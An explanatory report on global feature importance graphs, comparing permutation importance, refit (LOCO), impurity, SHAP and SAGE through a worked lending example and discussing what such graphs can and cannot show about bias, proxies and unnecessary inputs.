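# Global feature importance graphs: finding biased or unnecessary inputs in a model

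## What an importance graph shows and what it means to rely on an input

A global feature importance graph is a bar chart with one bar for each input of a predictive model. The length of each bar summarises how much the model depends on that input over a whole dataset, and the longest bar is usually at the top. Banks, courts and public agencies use such models to score people. Analysts check the graph for long bars on inputs that the model should not use, such as an applicant's sex, and for bars near zero on inputs that it may not need, such as a record number.

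The word "depends" in that description is vague. Many methods produce this kind of graph, and Molnar points out in *Methods Overview* that each defines importance differently. Two analysts can therefore draw different graphs of the same model without either making a mistake. Neither graph shows whether the model is biased, though someone checking for bias may think it does.

### The lending example

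Suppose a lender keeps a table of past loans with one row per borrower. One column holds the outcome, the borrower's arrears. Each of the other columns is a feature, or input, and holds a fact that the lender knew at the time of the application. (rafalab's *Notation and terminology*, a beginner's text, also divides data into outcome and features.) A training algorithm takes the table and returns a model, a fixed rule that turns any row of feature values into a number, called the prediction. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines the algorithm and the model separately. The distinction matters because some tests of importance examine the finished model and others run the algorithm again.

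An error measure, or loss, scores how far a prediction is from the true value (Google, *Machine Learning Glossary*). The difference is often squared, so a prediction of 1.0 for a borrower whose arrears come to 1.5 has a squared error of 0.25. The model's error is the average over many borrowers, and using borrowers who were not in the training table gives a fairer estimate of its error on new ones.

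The example needs only two facts about each applicant. R is a residence index, a number that summarises the neighbourhood. D is a debt ratio, the applicant's debts relative to income. Both are on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, both follow a normal distribution, and they are independent of each other. The outcome y, also on a scale where 0 is average, follows the formula

y = R + 0.4D + noise

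where the noise has mean 0, has no connection with R or D, and stands for everything about arrears that the two columns cannot predict. A real lender never sees the formula behind its data. Here it is in plain view, which makes it possible to check whether a graph is right.

Two versions of the model predict y:

- **Version A** reads R from one column with weight 1. Its prediction is R + 0.4D.
- **Version B** reads R from four identical columns, R1 to R4, with weight 0.25 each. Its prediction is 0.25R1 + 0.25R2 + 0.25R3 + 0.25R4 + 0.4D.

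A lender that buys the same neighbourhood data from several suppliers would end up with something close to four copies of one column. Any four weights that add up to 1 would predict equally well, and the example gives each copy the same weight.

For an applicant with R = 1.2 and D = −0.5, Version A predicts 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. In Version B, each of the four copies of R contributes 0.3, for a total of 1.2, so the prediction is again 1.0. The two versions give the same prediction for every applicant, so a lender would make the same decisions with either one, with the same errors and the same gaps between groups. Yet a graph of Version A has two bars and a graph of Version B has five.

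Models that different analysts build usually differ by more than this. Fisher and colleagues discuss the Rashomon effect, in which many models may fit the data almost equally well while drawing on different inputs. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. A bar in an importance graph therefore shows only how much one model relies on an input. *Permutation feature importance*, a manual page for the software library scikit-learn, warns that its measure reflects a feature's importance to a particular model, not its intrinsic predictive value.

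### The whole dataset and the single decision

An applicant whom the lender turns down needs a local explanation, which concerns one prediction, to learn why, because a global graph does not explain individual decisions. For her, the local explanation would show that the residence index raised the predicted arrears and the debt ratio lowered them slightly. For her neighbour with heavy debts, the debt ratio would raise them.

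SHAP is a software library that splits each prediction into shares, one for each feature. The manual page for its *bar plot* includes both a local and a global graph. The example model, trained on 2,000 people from an income dataset, predicts who earned over $50,000 in the 1990s. The local graph shows the shares for one person's prediction. The global graph shows the average size of each feature's shares across everyone in the sample, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.

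Averaging can hide an input that matters a great deal to a few people. If a column moves the score of one applicant in a hundred by 10 points and leaves the rest alone, its average effect is 0.1 points. A second column that moves every score by 0.2 points gets a bar twice as long, although it may never change a decision. *VARSHAP* (2025) notes that a global view can obscure nuances that local attributions reveal. Molnar advises using local methods for edge cases and odd predictions, and global ones for improving the model as a whole. An audit for bias needs both, since the few people with odd predictions may all belong to one group.

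### Protected attributes, proxies and unnecessary inputs

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law or a policy restricts unequal treatment. Lists of these attributes vary, though nearly all include sex. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* names nine, including sex, race, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The US credit statute, set out in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. It also bars lenders from discriminating against applicants because their income comes from public assistance. A column that marks benefit recipients is therefore off limits in itself to an American lender, but receiving benefits is not on the British list.

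Removing the protected columns does not remove the information in them. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a bank trains a model on twenty years of loans without any column for skin colour, and the model predicts default from postcodes instead. The postcode is then a possible proxy, an input that can stand in for a protected attribute because it carries information about it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives a loan applicant's high school as a proxy for race, and the amount of paternity leave an employee took as a proxy for sex.

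Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, adds surnames and occupations, and suggests that the length of a credit history could be a proxy for age. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, also explains why a simple correlation check can miss proxies. For example, a yes-or-no column might read "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for only a few people inside it. Across the whole dataset, the column correlates only weakly with membership, but anyone with a "yes" is certainly in the group, and a flexible model can treat those people differently.

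How strong the link must be is debatable. Sharma cites a narrower definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. The objection is that the same column could then be a proxy in one prediction task and harmless in another. The broad definition is awkward too, because it covers credit scores, which differ between demographic groups but which practitioners accept as inputs, according to Sharma. Calling a column a proxy in the broad sense therefore describes the information it carries but doesn't settle whether a lender may use it. In the lending example, R is the obvious candidate for a proxy, but whether it is one depends on who lives where, which the formula doesn't show.

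An input is unnecessary if removing it and retraining the model leaves performance on new data practically unchanged. Some inputs are unnecessary because they carry no useful information. A record number is usually like this, as are the two columns of random values that scikit-learn's manual page adds to data on Titanic passengers. Others are unnecessary because they repeat what the model can get elsewhere, like each of the four residence columns in Version B. If R3 is dropped and the model retrained, the remaining three supply the same information, but dropping all four removes it. Whether a column is unnecessary therefore depends on which other columns the model has, so finding that each of the four is unnecessary doesn't justify deleting them all.

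### Four questions about one input

When someone asks whether a model "uses" sex or postcode, the question may be any of these:

- **Output:** does the prediction change when this input changes?
- **Accuracy:** does the model's accuracy depend on this input?
- **Disparity:** does this input produce a group disparity, that is, a difference between groups in average score, selection rate or error rate?
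- **Cause:** does this input cause the outcome in the world?

In this report, a model relies on an input if changing that input alone changes the model's output in some cases. Importance graphs measure either how sensitive the output is to each feature or how much each feature helps the model predict accurately, a distinction *Rule of Thumb* (2026) uses to classify existing methods. Readers, however, tend to look to these graphs for evidence of disparity and causation.

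A feature can change a model's predictions without making them more accurate. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose prediction is simply the value of one feature, x1, while the outcome is unrelated to x1. The feature and the outcome both have mean 0 and variance 1. The model relies only on x1, and raising x1 by one raises the prediction by one. Its average squared error is 2, and shuffling x1 among the cases leaves the error at 2 because x1 had no connection to the outcome. Always predicting 0 would give a lower error of 1.

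This case also shows that "reliance" has conflicting meanings. Fisher and colleagues define "model reliance" as the error after scrambling an input divided by the error before. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubles, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance by their definition. The model that copies x1 scores exactly 1, although x1 determines every prediction. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a ratio of 1 that sex affects no one's score.

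Ewald and colleagues describe a second model, whose prediction is x1 − x2, on data where the two columns are identical and unrelated to the outcome. The columns cancel, so every prediction is 0 and the error is 1. Scrambling x1 stops the columns from cancelling and raises the error to 3. The model's accuracy depends on x1 in this test, even though x1 contains no information about the outcome.

Groups can be treated differently along the lines of a feature that has no effect on the model's output. Because the bank left skin colour out of its data, changing an applicant's skin colour alone cannot change the output, and a graph of the model has no bar for it. If postcodes follow ethnic lines, though, the bank may still refuse one group far more often than another. A feature can also affect the output without adding to a disparity. If two groups of applicants in the lending example have the same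 spread of debts, the debt ratio moves predictions and improves accuracy but adds nothing to the gap between the groups' average scores.

The importance of an input to a model's accuracy also does not show whether the model's outputs differ between groups. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They could not inspect it, so they fitted models that imitate its published scores, and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in predicting the score. Average scores could still differ between Black and white defendants, for instance because their recorded criminal histories differ.

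US law has terms for part of this distinction. Disparate treatment, in Sharma's summary, is the use of demographic information or proxies to reach decisions, which is close to the question about output. Disparate impact is a difference in adverse outcomes between groups, which is the question about disparity. How much disparate impact counts in lending is now disputed. The CFPB rule, from April 2026, states that the credit statute does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Two organisations sued over the rule in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups that represent them.

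An input can help a model predict an outcome without causing it. Suppose that the residence index R predicts arrears because people in some neighbourhoods have insecure jobs. If a borrower moves across town and keeps the same job, her residence index and predicted score change, but her ability to repay does not. R could still have the longest bar in the graph, and the bar would correctly describe the model. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for computing importance, states that importance does not imply a causal effect of the feature on the outcome.

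Causal questions need their own methods, which can rank features differently. *CAS* (2026) compares SHAP with a causal method on data from 5,099 people in a Pennsylvania bonus scheme. SHAP ranked features by their contribution to predictions, while the causal method ranked them by how much they explained why the bonus affected some people more than others. Sex was among the top features in the causal ranking, whereas SHAP emphasised other features, but both rankings can be right because they describe different things.

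An input can also affect the outcome and have zero importance. In another example from Ewald and colleagues, the outcome varies around x2, and x1 sets how widely it varies. Under squared error, the best prediction is x2, so the best model ignores x1. Every method that perturbs x1 and measures the change in error therefore assigns it zero importance, even though x1 determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

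## Choosing and computing an importance measure

When researchers asked practitioners from industry and science to choose between explanation methods, most relied on superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched their existing beliefs. Ewald and colleagues cite that study in their guide to importance measures as a sign that clear guidelines were missing.

For most importance measures, the analyst removes the information in one column and records how the model's error or predictions change. Ways to remove the information include shuffling the column, training a new model without it, and averaging over the values it might have had. The choices of what to record and how to remove the information account for most of the disagreement between graphs of the same model.

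### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but it works for any model that returns predictions. The steps are:

1. Compute the trained model's average error on borrowers who were not in the training table.
2. Shuffle one column among those borrowers and leave the other columns and the outcomes where they are.
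3. Run the same model on the shuffled table, without retraining, and compute the average error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.
5. Repeat with fresh shuffles, average the results, restore the column and move on to the next one.

In short:

permutation importance = average error with the column shuffled − average error with the column intact

Suppose the applicant with R = 1.2 and D = −0.5 in the lending example has arrears of 1.5. Version A predicts 1.0, so its squared error is 0.25. If the shuffle replaces her residence index with another applicant's value of −0.8, the prediction becomes −0.8 − 0.2 = −1.0. The squared error rises by 6.0 to 6.25. For some applicants the error falls, because the shuffled value happens to bring the prediction closer to the truth. The bar for R shows the average change in squared error across all applicants.

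For Version A that average has an exact value. Call the shuffled-in value R′. The outcome is R + 0.4D + noise and the prediction is now R′ + 0.4D, so the prediction misses by

R − R′ + noise

R and R′ are independent because they belong to different applicants, and each has variance 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so shuffling R raises the average squared error from the variance of the noise to 1 + 1 + the variance of the noise. The permutation importance of R is therefore 2.0. Shuffling D makes the prediction error 0.4(D − D′) + noise, so the permutation importance of D is 0.4² × 2 = 0.32.

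The general rule is 2 × weight² × variance of the input. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove it for linear models whose weights minimise the squared error on the training data. That condition matters. Fisher and colleagues derive a formula for linear models with any weights, and for independent inputs it comes down to

2 × weight × covariance of the input with the outcome

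R's covariance with the outcome is 1, so the two formulas agree on Version A. But if the lender halved R's weight to 0.5, the squared-weight rule would give 0.5, while the actual importance would be 1.0. A column that doesn't covary with the outcome scores zero whatever its weight, which is why the importance was zero for the model that copies an irrelevant input.

The rule is a fair guide to other kinds of model when the inputs are independent. Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten inputs of known weight and trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on it. With independent inputs, all three kinds of model put the inputs in the order of their true weights. (With correlated inputs, only the linear models did.)

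The bar lengths are less exact. The *xplainfi* paper includes a simulation in which the outcome is 2x1 + x3 plus a little noise. The rule gives importances of 8 for x1 and 2 for x3, but those computed from a random forest were 6.67 and 1.82. Forests average their training cases, which pulls extreme predictions towards the middle and probably explains most of the shortfall.

Software differs in whether it reports the rise in error as a difference or as a ratio, which Fisher and colleagues use. The ratio depends on the noise, which cancels out of the difference. If the noise in the lending example has variance 0.5, shuffling R multiplies the error by 5. If it has variance 2, the error only doubles, although R has the same weight in both cases. But the difference depends on the units of the outcome, so measuring arrears in pence instead of pounds makes every bar 10,000 times longer.

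Taking the square root of the error also changes the proportions. If the noise has variance 0.25, the root of the average squared error is 0.5 before shuffling. It rises by 1.0 when the analyst shuffles R and by about 0.26 when she shuffles D, so the bar for R is about four times as long as the bar for D, compared with six times under squared error. The order of the bars stays the same. In the *xplainfi* developers' comparison of packages, the one that used the root gave the same ranking as the others but different scores.

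### Refit importance

Shuffling leaves the model with a column of wrong values. Refit importance removes the column before training. Its usual name is LOCO, for "leave one covariate out", covariate being another word for feature. The analyst does the following:

1. Train a model on all the columns and compute its error on new cases.
2. Delete one column, run the same training algorithm on what remains, and compute the new model's error on the same cases.
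3. Subtract the first error from the second.

refit importance = average error of the model trained without the column − average error of the full model

In the lending example, the best model without R predicts 0.4D. It misses by R + noise, so the error rises by the variance of R, which is 1.0. Without D, the error rises by 0.4² = 0.16. Both figures are half the permutation importance. A model trained without R treats every applicant as having an average residence index, whereas the shuffled model uses another applicant's index, whose variance adds to the error.

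Fisher and colleagues argue that refit importance doesn't measure how much any one model relies on the column, because it compares two models. They call it algorithm reliance, since the two models have the training algorithm in common. Refit importance is useful to a lender deciding whether to keep paying for a column of data. An auditor judging the model that scored last year's applicants needs a different measure, because one of the two models being compared was never used.

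An analyst can also do the reverse, training a model on one column alone and comparing it with a model that has no columns. *xplainfi* offers this "leave one in" measure but describes it as rarely useful for single features, because simpler statistics already describe how one column relates to the outcome. It can also miss columns that are useful only in combination. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two independent yes-or-no columns and an outcome that is "yes" exactly when the two differ. Neither column helps predict the outcome on its own, even though the two together predict it perfectly.

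### Impurity, gain and split counts

Software that trains decision trees often reports importance as a by-product of training. A decision tree sorts the training cases into groups by a series of splits, such as "is R above 0.3?". At each split, the algorithm picks the column and cut point that most reduce impurity, which is how mixed the outcomes are within the groups. For a numerical outcome, impurity is the sum of squared distances from the group's mean. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common measure is the chance that two random draws from the group have different outcomes.

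Impurity importance adds up the reductions from every split on a column:

impurity importance = sum, over all splits on the column, of (impurity before the split − impurity after it)

In a forest, the software averages each column's importance over the trees and usually rescales the averages so that they add up to 1.

Suppose four borrowers have arrears of 0, 1, 3 and 4. The mean is 2, and the squared distances from it add up to 10. A first split on R separates {0, 1} from {3, 4}. Within each pair, the squared distances from the pair's own mean add up to 0.5, so the total falls from 10 to 1 and R is credited with 9. Splitting each pair on D removes the remaining 0.5 from each, so D is credited with 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, the importances are 0.9 for R and 0.1 for D.

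Gain is the equivalent for boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. It measures how much each split lowers the training loss. Some libraries report the total for each column and others the average per split, and the two can rank columns differently. A split count is the number of times the model splits on a column. In the four-borrower tree, R has one split and D has two, so a graph of split counts ranks D first, although R accounts for nine tenths of the improvement.

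Impurity importance also favours columns with many distinct values, or, as Hooker and Mentch put it, features with more potential split points. For example, we could add two columns unrelated to arrears to the data on the four borrowers, a yes-or-no column with two of each answer in random order and a random record number. The yes-or-no column can divide the borrowers in only one way. Averaged over all arrangements, that split removes 3.3 of the 10 units of impurity by chance. The record number has four distinct values and so three cut points, and the algorithm picks the one that removes the most impurity, which is 6.2 units on average. If the algorithm keeps splitting on the record number, every borrower ends up in a group of one and the column gets credit for all 10 units.

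The impurity importance calculation doesn't use data on new borrowers, for whom the record number would be useless. This makes it a poor tool for finding either unnecessary inputs or bias. The record number may rank near the top, and an analyst may overlook sex because the measure tends to score columns with thousands of values, such as income and postcode, higher than a column with two. Corrections exist, including one that Hooker and Mentch cite, but an analyst with new data can simply compute permutation importance on that data.

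### SHAP values

SHAP divides a prediction into shares, called SHAP values, using a formula from game theory. There, the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers applied the formula to models. The features are the players, and every subset S of them must have a payoff, v(S).

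For SHAP, the analyst keeps the applicant's own values for the features in S and fills in the rest from other people's records, called the background data. The payoff v(S) is the model's average prediction across these filled-in versions of the applicant, minus its average prediction on the background data, so v is 0 when S is empty.

The contribution of a feature i to a subset S is how much the payoff changes when i joins. Features can join in any order, and the Shapley value is the average contribution over all the orders:

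φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. The number of features is p, the number of features in S is |S|, and the exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

With two features there are only two orders, and the fraction is always ½:

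φ(R) = ½ [v(R) − v(none)] + ½ [v(R and D) − v(D)]

For the applicant with R = 1.2 and D = −0.5, and background data in which both features average 0, Version A gives v(R) = 1.2, v(D) = −0.2 and v(R and D) = 1.0. Then

φ(R) = ½ (1.2 − 0) + ½ (1.0 + 0.2) = 1.2

φ(D) = ½ (−0.2 − 0) + ½ (1.0 − 1.2) = −0.2

The two shares add up to the prediction of 1.0. Averaging over orders makes no difference here because the model adds its inputs, but it does matter for a model that multiplies them. If the prediction were R × D, which is −0.6 for this applicant, the first feature to join would contribute 0 and the second would contribute −0.6. Averaging over both orders gives each feature −0.3.

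The Shapley value is the only division of the full payoff that meets three conditions listed by Kumar and colleagues. Features that contribute equally to every subset get equal shares, a feature that never contributes gets nothing, and when two payoffs are added together, the shares add too. The division is unique only once someone has chosen the payoff, so SHAP is less settled than it sounds. Some versions fill in the missing features from anyone in the background data, while others use only people who are plausible given the features already fixed. Both produce Shapley values for the same prediction, but the values can differ. They agree in Version A because R and D are independent.

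The bar in a global SHAP graph is the average size of these shares, known as mean absolute SHAP. In a linear model with independent inputs, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the distance of the person's value from the background average. In Version A the background average is 0, so the SHAP value of R is R itself, and its bar is the average size of a number from the standard normal distribution:

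average of |R| = 2 × ∫ from 0 to ∞ of r × e^(−r²/2) / √(2π) dr = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

The bar for R is 0.80 and the bar for D is 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32. D's permutation importance was also 0.32, but this is a coincidence, because one figure is in units of arrears and the other is in squared units.

### SAGE

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) applies the same formula to a different payoff, the model's accuracy. The payoff v(S) is how much lower the average error is than that of a constant prediction when only the features in S are known and the analyst averages the model's predictions over the other features.

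In Version A, knowing R alone lowers the squared error by 1.0, knowing D alone lowers it by 0.16, and knowing both lowers it by 1.16. The formula gives

SAGE(R) = ½ (1.0 − 0) + ½ (1.16 − 0.16) = 1.0

and 0.16 for D. The shares always add up to the total improvement, here 1.16, so a reader can take them as parts of a whole.

The measures now line up as follows for Version A:

| Measure | R | D | R's bar divided by D's |
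|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2.00 | 0.32 | 6.25 |
| Refit importance | 1.00 | 0.16 | 6.25 |
| SAGE | 1.00 | 0.16 | 6.25 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.80 | 0.32 | 2.5 |

Mean absolute SHAP grows in proportion to the weight, while the other measures grow with its square. A graph based on squared error therefore makes strong inputs look more dominant and weak ones closer to negligible. The debt ratio has 40% of the weight of the residence index, but its bar is only 16% as long in the first three rows.

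Refit importance and SAGE match here only because the inputs are independent and the model adds them up. They give different values for the outcome that is "yes" exactly when two columns differ. Suppose the answers are coded as 0 and 1 and a model predicts them perfectly. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, so the model's total improvement is 0.25, and SAGE gives each column half of it, 0.125. Refit importance gives each column the full 0.25, because a model retrained without that column does no better than the constant prediction. The two bars therefore add up to twice the total improvement. Permutation importance is 0.5 for each column, because the model is confidently wrong half the time when a column is shuffled, which gives it a larger error than the constant prediction. Training on one column alone gives that column an importance of 0.

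### Error or output

The difference between measuring error and measuring output is clearest for a bad model, such as the earlier one from Ewald and colleagues that copies an irrelevant input, x1. The mean absolute SHAP of x1 is 0.80, the same as for the useful column R in Version A. The permutation importance of x1 is 0, and its SAGE value is −1 because a constant prediction would lower the squared error from 2 to 1. All three values are correct, since x1 changes every prediction but the model would have a lower error without it.

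Someone checking for bias should start with an output measure, because an applicant whose score depends on her sex is affected even if the score is accurate. Mean absolute SHAP is one such measure. A simpler one, related to work that Fisher and colleagues cite, shuffles an input, as permutation importance does, but records how much the predictions change instead of how much the error rises. In Version A, the predictions change by an average of 1.13 when R is shuffled and 0.45 when D is shuffled.

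Output measures also work without outcome data, which lenders often lack. A rejected applicant doesn't get the loan, so the lender has no repayment record to compare with the model's prediction. Any measure based on error can therefore cover only accepted applicants, and if the lender rejected one group more often than another, that group will be underrepresented in the data behind the graph.

For finding unnecessary inputs the preference is reversed, because only an error measure shows whether a column improves the predictions.

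### One model or the training algorithm

*xplainfi* distinguishes between importance scores that describe a single trained model, the training algorithm, and the real-world relationship that the model approximates. The algorithm would have produced a slightly different model from a different sample of borrowers, so to describe it, the analyst runs it on many random subsets of the data, computes the importance for each resulting model and averages the scores. Unlike the models retrained in LOCO, these keep all their columns. Describing the real-world relationship requires the best possible predictor. Nobody has one, so analysts approximate it by combining many kinds of model.

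Permutation importance can be measured for a single model or for the algorithm that trains it. SHAP values describe a single model unless the analyst computes them for many models. For a bias complaint about past decisions, the right target is the single model the lender used, because an average over models it might have trained is weak evidence about that one.

Ewald and colleagues give an example of what happens when someone doesn't settle this beforehand. A data scientist studies bicycle rentals over 731 days, with 12 features such as temperature, season, humidity and day of the week. She trains a random forest to predict daily rentals. Its typical error is 623 rentals and its R² is 0.90, meaning that its squared error on new days is 90% lower than if she had always predicted the average. To learn which features matter for rentals, she computes permutation importance and LOCO, but the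 two graphs rank the features differently.

The guide is inconsistent about which features rank highest. Its introduction puts temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 in the top six of both graphs. A later passage lists the top features under LOCO as weather situation, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday, which leaves out humidity and the number of days. The explanation of why the graphs disagree doesn't depend on which list is correct.

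Permutation importance measured how much worse this forest's predictions get when one column is shuffled so that it no longer matches the rest of each day's data. They can get much worse even if the column adds no information beyond the others. Ewald and colleagues warn that the top features in the permutation graph may not even be associated with rentals. LOCO measured how much information a column adds, by comparing the forest with one trained without that column. If the month and the season provide most of the information in temperature, the forest trained without temperature predicts almost as well. Ewald and colleagues conclude that the top features in the LOCO graph are associated with rentals even when all the other features are known.

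That conclusion is a little too strong. The result behind it assumes that the full and retrained models are both the best possible, which is virtually impossible to guarantee, according to the guide itself. A small positive LOCO score can also come from chance. In practice, it is still easy to choose between the two graphs. A rental company worried that a faulty thermometer could ruin tomorrow's forecast should look at permutation importance, and one deciding whether to stop paying for weather data should look at LOCO.

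### Data, repeats and cost

**Training or test data.** Ewald and colleagues call it crucial to compute importance on data that the model has not seen, and cite an experiment in which columns of random noise appeared important on the training data. Fisher and colleagues prove that an analyst can train a model and measure importance on the same cases if there is enough data and the class of models is simple enough. The lender's two-input formula would qualify, but a large forest or a neural network can memorise individual borrowers, so unseen data is safer for those models. Breiman's original method avoids the problem without setting data aside, because it tests each tree of the forest on the rows that were not used to grow it. When data are scarce, the analyst can split them several times so that each case serves as test data in turn.

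**Number of repeats.** Each shuffle gives a slightly different answer. In one run reported in *xplainfi*, two shuffles of the same column raised the error from 0.07 to 6.46 and 6.68. Averaging over more shuffles reduces this variation by the square root of their number, so four times as many shuffles halve it. The examples in *xplainfi* use 10 or 15 shuffles, and its comparison of packages uses 50. Fisher and colleagues avoid random shuffling by pairing every person's value with every other person's record. This takes 999,000 predictions per column for 1,000 people, though they derive a shortcut for linear models.

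More shuffles don't reduce the variation from other sources, such as which borrowers happened to be in the training data. To measure that variation, the analyst has to retrain the model on resampled data. *xplainfi* cites two studies, one recommending 10 to 15 random resamples and the other 25.

**Background data for SHAP.** The background data determine what an applicant is compared with. Suppose the lender fills in missing features only from borrowers it approved, and their residence index averages −0.5. For the applicant with R = 1.2, the share of R rises from 1.2 to 1.7. Over all applicants, the mean absolute SHAP value of R rises from 0.80 to 0.90, while the bar for D stays the same if approved borrowers have average debts. Because R's importance can change this way without any change to the model, an analyst should state who is in the background data and use the same people when comparing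 two models.

**Computing time.** For a lender with 20 columns and 5,000 test cases, shuffling each column 30 times requires 3 million predictions, which most tabular models can make quickly. LOCO requires 20 extra rounds of training, or several times that if training involves randomness and the analyst repeats each round. An exact Shapley calculation would need the payoff of all 2²⁰ (over a million) subsets of columns. Kumar and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses the structure of trees to compute SHAP values efficiently. For other models, software samples some of the subsets.

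SAGE also relies on sampling. In *xplainfi*, one version of SAGE defaults to 10 random feature orders and 100 fillings per case, according to Burk's manual for the package, *Feature Importance Methods for Global Explanations*. With 20 columns, that makes 201 subsets and about 100 million predictions. The option to stop early once the estimates settle can reduce the number of predictions.

Software availability probably influences the choice of measure as much as the computation required does. Of the nine packages that *xplainfi* compares, itself included, seven compute permutation importance and only two compute LOCO.

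### Matching the measure to the question

None of these measures compares groups of people or tests for causes. When inputs are correlated, another option is conditional importance, which replaces a value only with values that are plausible given the person's other features.

| Question | Measure | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| How far does this input move the model's predictions? | Mean absolute SHAP | The trained model and background data |
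| How much accuracy does this model lose if the column is scrambled? | Permutation importance | The trained model and test data with outcomes |
| How much does the training algorithm tend to depend on the column? | Permutation importance, averaged over models trained on different samples | The training algorithm and data with outcomes |
| How much accuracy would a new model lose without the column? | Refit importance (LOCO) | The training algorithm, with one more round of training per column |
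| How does the model's total accuracy divide among its inputs? | SAGE | The trained model, test data with outcomes and a good deal of computing time |
| How well does the column predict on its own? | A model trained on that column alone | The training algorithm and data with outcomes |
| Which columns did the trees use to fit the training data? | Impurity importance or gain | A tree-based model; a rough check only |
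| How often did the trees split on the column? | Split count | A tree-based model; a rough check only |

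## Drawing and reading the graph

The simplest importance graph lists the inputs down the side, with a horizontal bar for each one and a scale at the bottom. The scale's unit depends on the measure. In a graph of permutation importance, Version A's bar for R ends at 2.0, in squared units of arrears. In a graph of mean absolute SHAP, it ends at 0.80, in units of arrears.

For models that answer yes or no, SHAP graphs often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 1.0 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. That raises a 50% chance of default to 73%, but a 2% chance to only about 5%, so the length of a bar in log-odds can't be converted to a fixed number of percentage points.

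A bar also doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect. R's bar would be just as long if a high residence index lowered the predicted arrears instead of raising them. A reader who sees a long bar for age can't tell whether the model favours older applicants or younger ones.

### Inputs that drop off the chart

SHAP's bar chart has ten bars by default. If the model has more features than that, the last bar sums the remaining ones, as it does in the related package shapiq. If a lender's model has 20 features and sex ranks twelfth, the default chart has no bar labelled "sex". The reader can see from the combined bar that some features are not shown separately, but not that sex is one of them. For a bias check, the analyst should raise the limit to the number of features, or list the importance and rank of every protected attribute and suspected proxy next to the chart.

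The ranking determines which inputs fall below the limit. SHAP ranks inputs by mean absolute value, which emphasises broad average effects over rare, large ones, according to its manual page *beeswarm plot*. The same page shows how to rank by the maximum instead.

Suppose one input marks the 2% of applicants who receive public assistance and moves their scores by 1.0, which averages 0.02 over all applicants. A second input, the branch where they applied, moves every score by 0.05. The branch ranks first by the mean, with a bar two and a half times as long, but public assistance ranks first by the maximum, at 1.0 to 0.05. The maximum is the better guide here because a change of 1.0 can easily turn an approval into a refusal, while a change of 0.05 rarely will.

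The mean absolute SHAP value for public assistance would be a little higher than 0.02, because SHAP values measure distance from the background average, which already includes the 2% of people with the extra 1.0. If the model adds up its inputs, each marked applicant gets a SHAP value of 0.98 and everyone else gets −0.02. The mean absolute value is then 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.039, which is still below the branch's 0.05.

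The general formula for a yes-or-no input in such a model is

mean absolute SHAP = 2 × p × (1 − p) × size of the effect

where p is the share of people marked "yes". If a model takes 1.0 off the score of everyone in a group, the bar is 0.50 long when the group makes up half of the applicants and 0.039 long when it makes up 2%. The treatment of each member is identical, but the bar for the small group is almost 13 times shorter. Permutation importance shrinks in the same way, because shuffling the column gives only 3.9% of applicants a different answer. Comparing the bar for sex with the bar for a small religious minority therefore partly compares the sizes of the groups.

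Ranking by the maximum makes each input's position depend on a single applicant, so one odd record can send an input to the top. The maximum also tends to grow with the sample size. It is more robust to count the applicants whose scores an input moves enough to change the decision.

### One dot per person

A beeswarm plot has a row for each input, and each row has one dot per person. The dot's horizontal position is that person's SHAP value for the input. Dots with similar SHAP values pile up, so a row is thickest at the most common values. The dot's colour shows the person's value of the input, from blue for low to red for high.

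In Version A, the applicant with R = 1.2 and D = −0.5 has a reddish dot at 1.2 in the row for R and a bluish dot at −0.2 in the row for D. Across all applicants, both rows shade evenly from blue on the left to red on the right, and the row for D is 40% as wide as the row for R. In SHAP's income example, the blue dots for age lie to the left, so being young lowers the predicted chance of earning over $50,000.

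Other rows have no such gradient. In SHAP's *Scatter Density vs. Violin Plot*, which describes a smoothed version of the graph, high and low values of an input called s6 are spread fairly evenly on both sides. According to the manual, this is because the effect of s6 depends on other inputs.

A beeswarm plot is more useful than a bar chart for a protected attribute because it shows which group gains and which loses. It can also reveal a large effect on a few people. The applicants on public assistance would form a separate clump at 0.98, far from the pile at −0.02, if the input ranked high enough to get a row. Like the bar chart, SHAP's beeswarm plot ranks the features by the mean and shows at most ten rows by default.

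Smaller effects on small groups are harder to see. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), which uses a beeswarm plot to present a model of heart disease risk, advises against the format when important subgroups have very few patients, because the majority's dots can overshadow theirs. Readers also can't follow one person from row to row. If a model penalises older women but not older men, the dots spread out in the rows for both age and sex, but the plot doesn't connect an applicant's dot in one row with her dot in the other.

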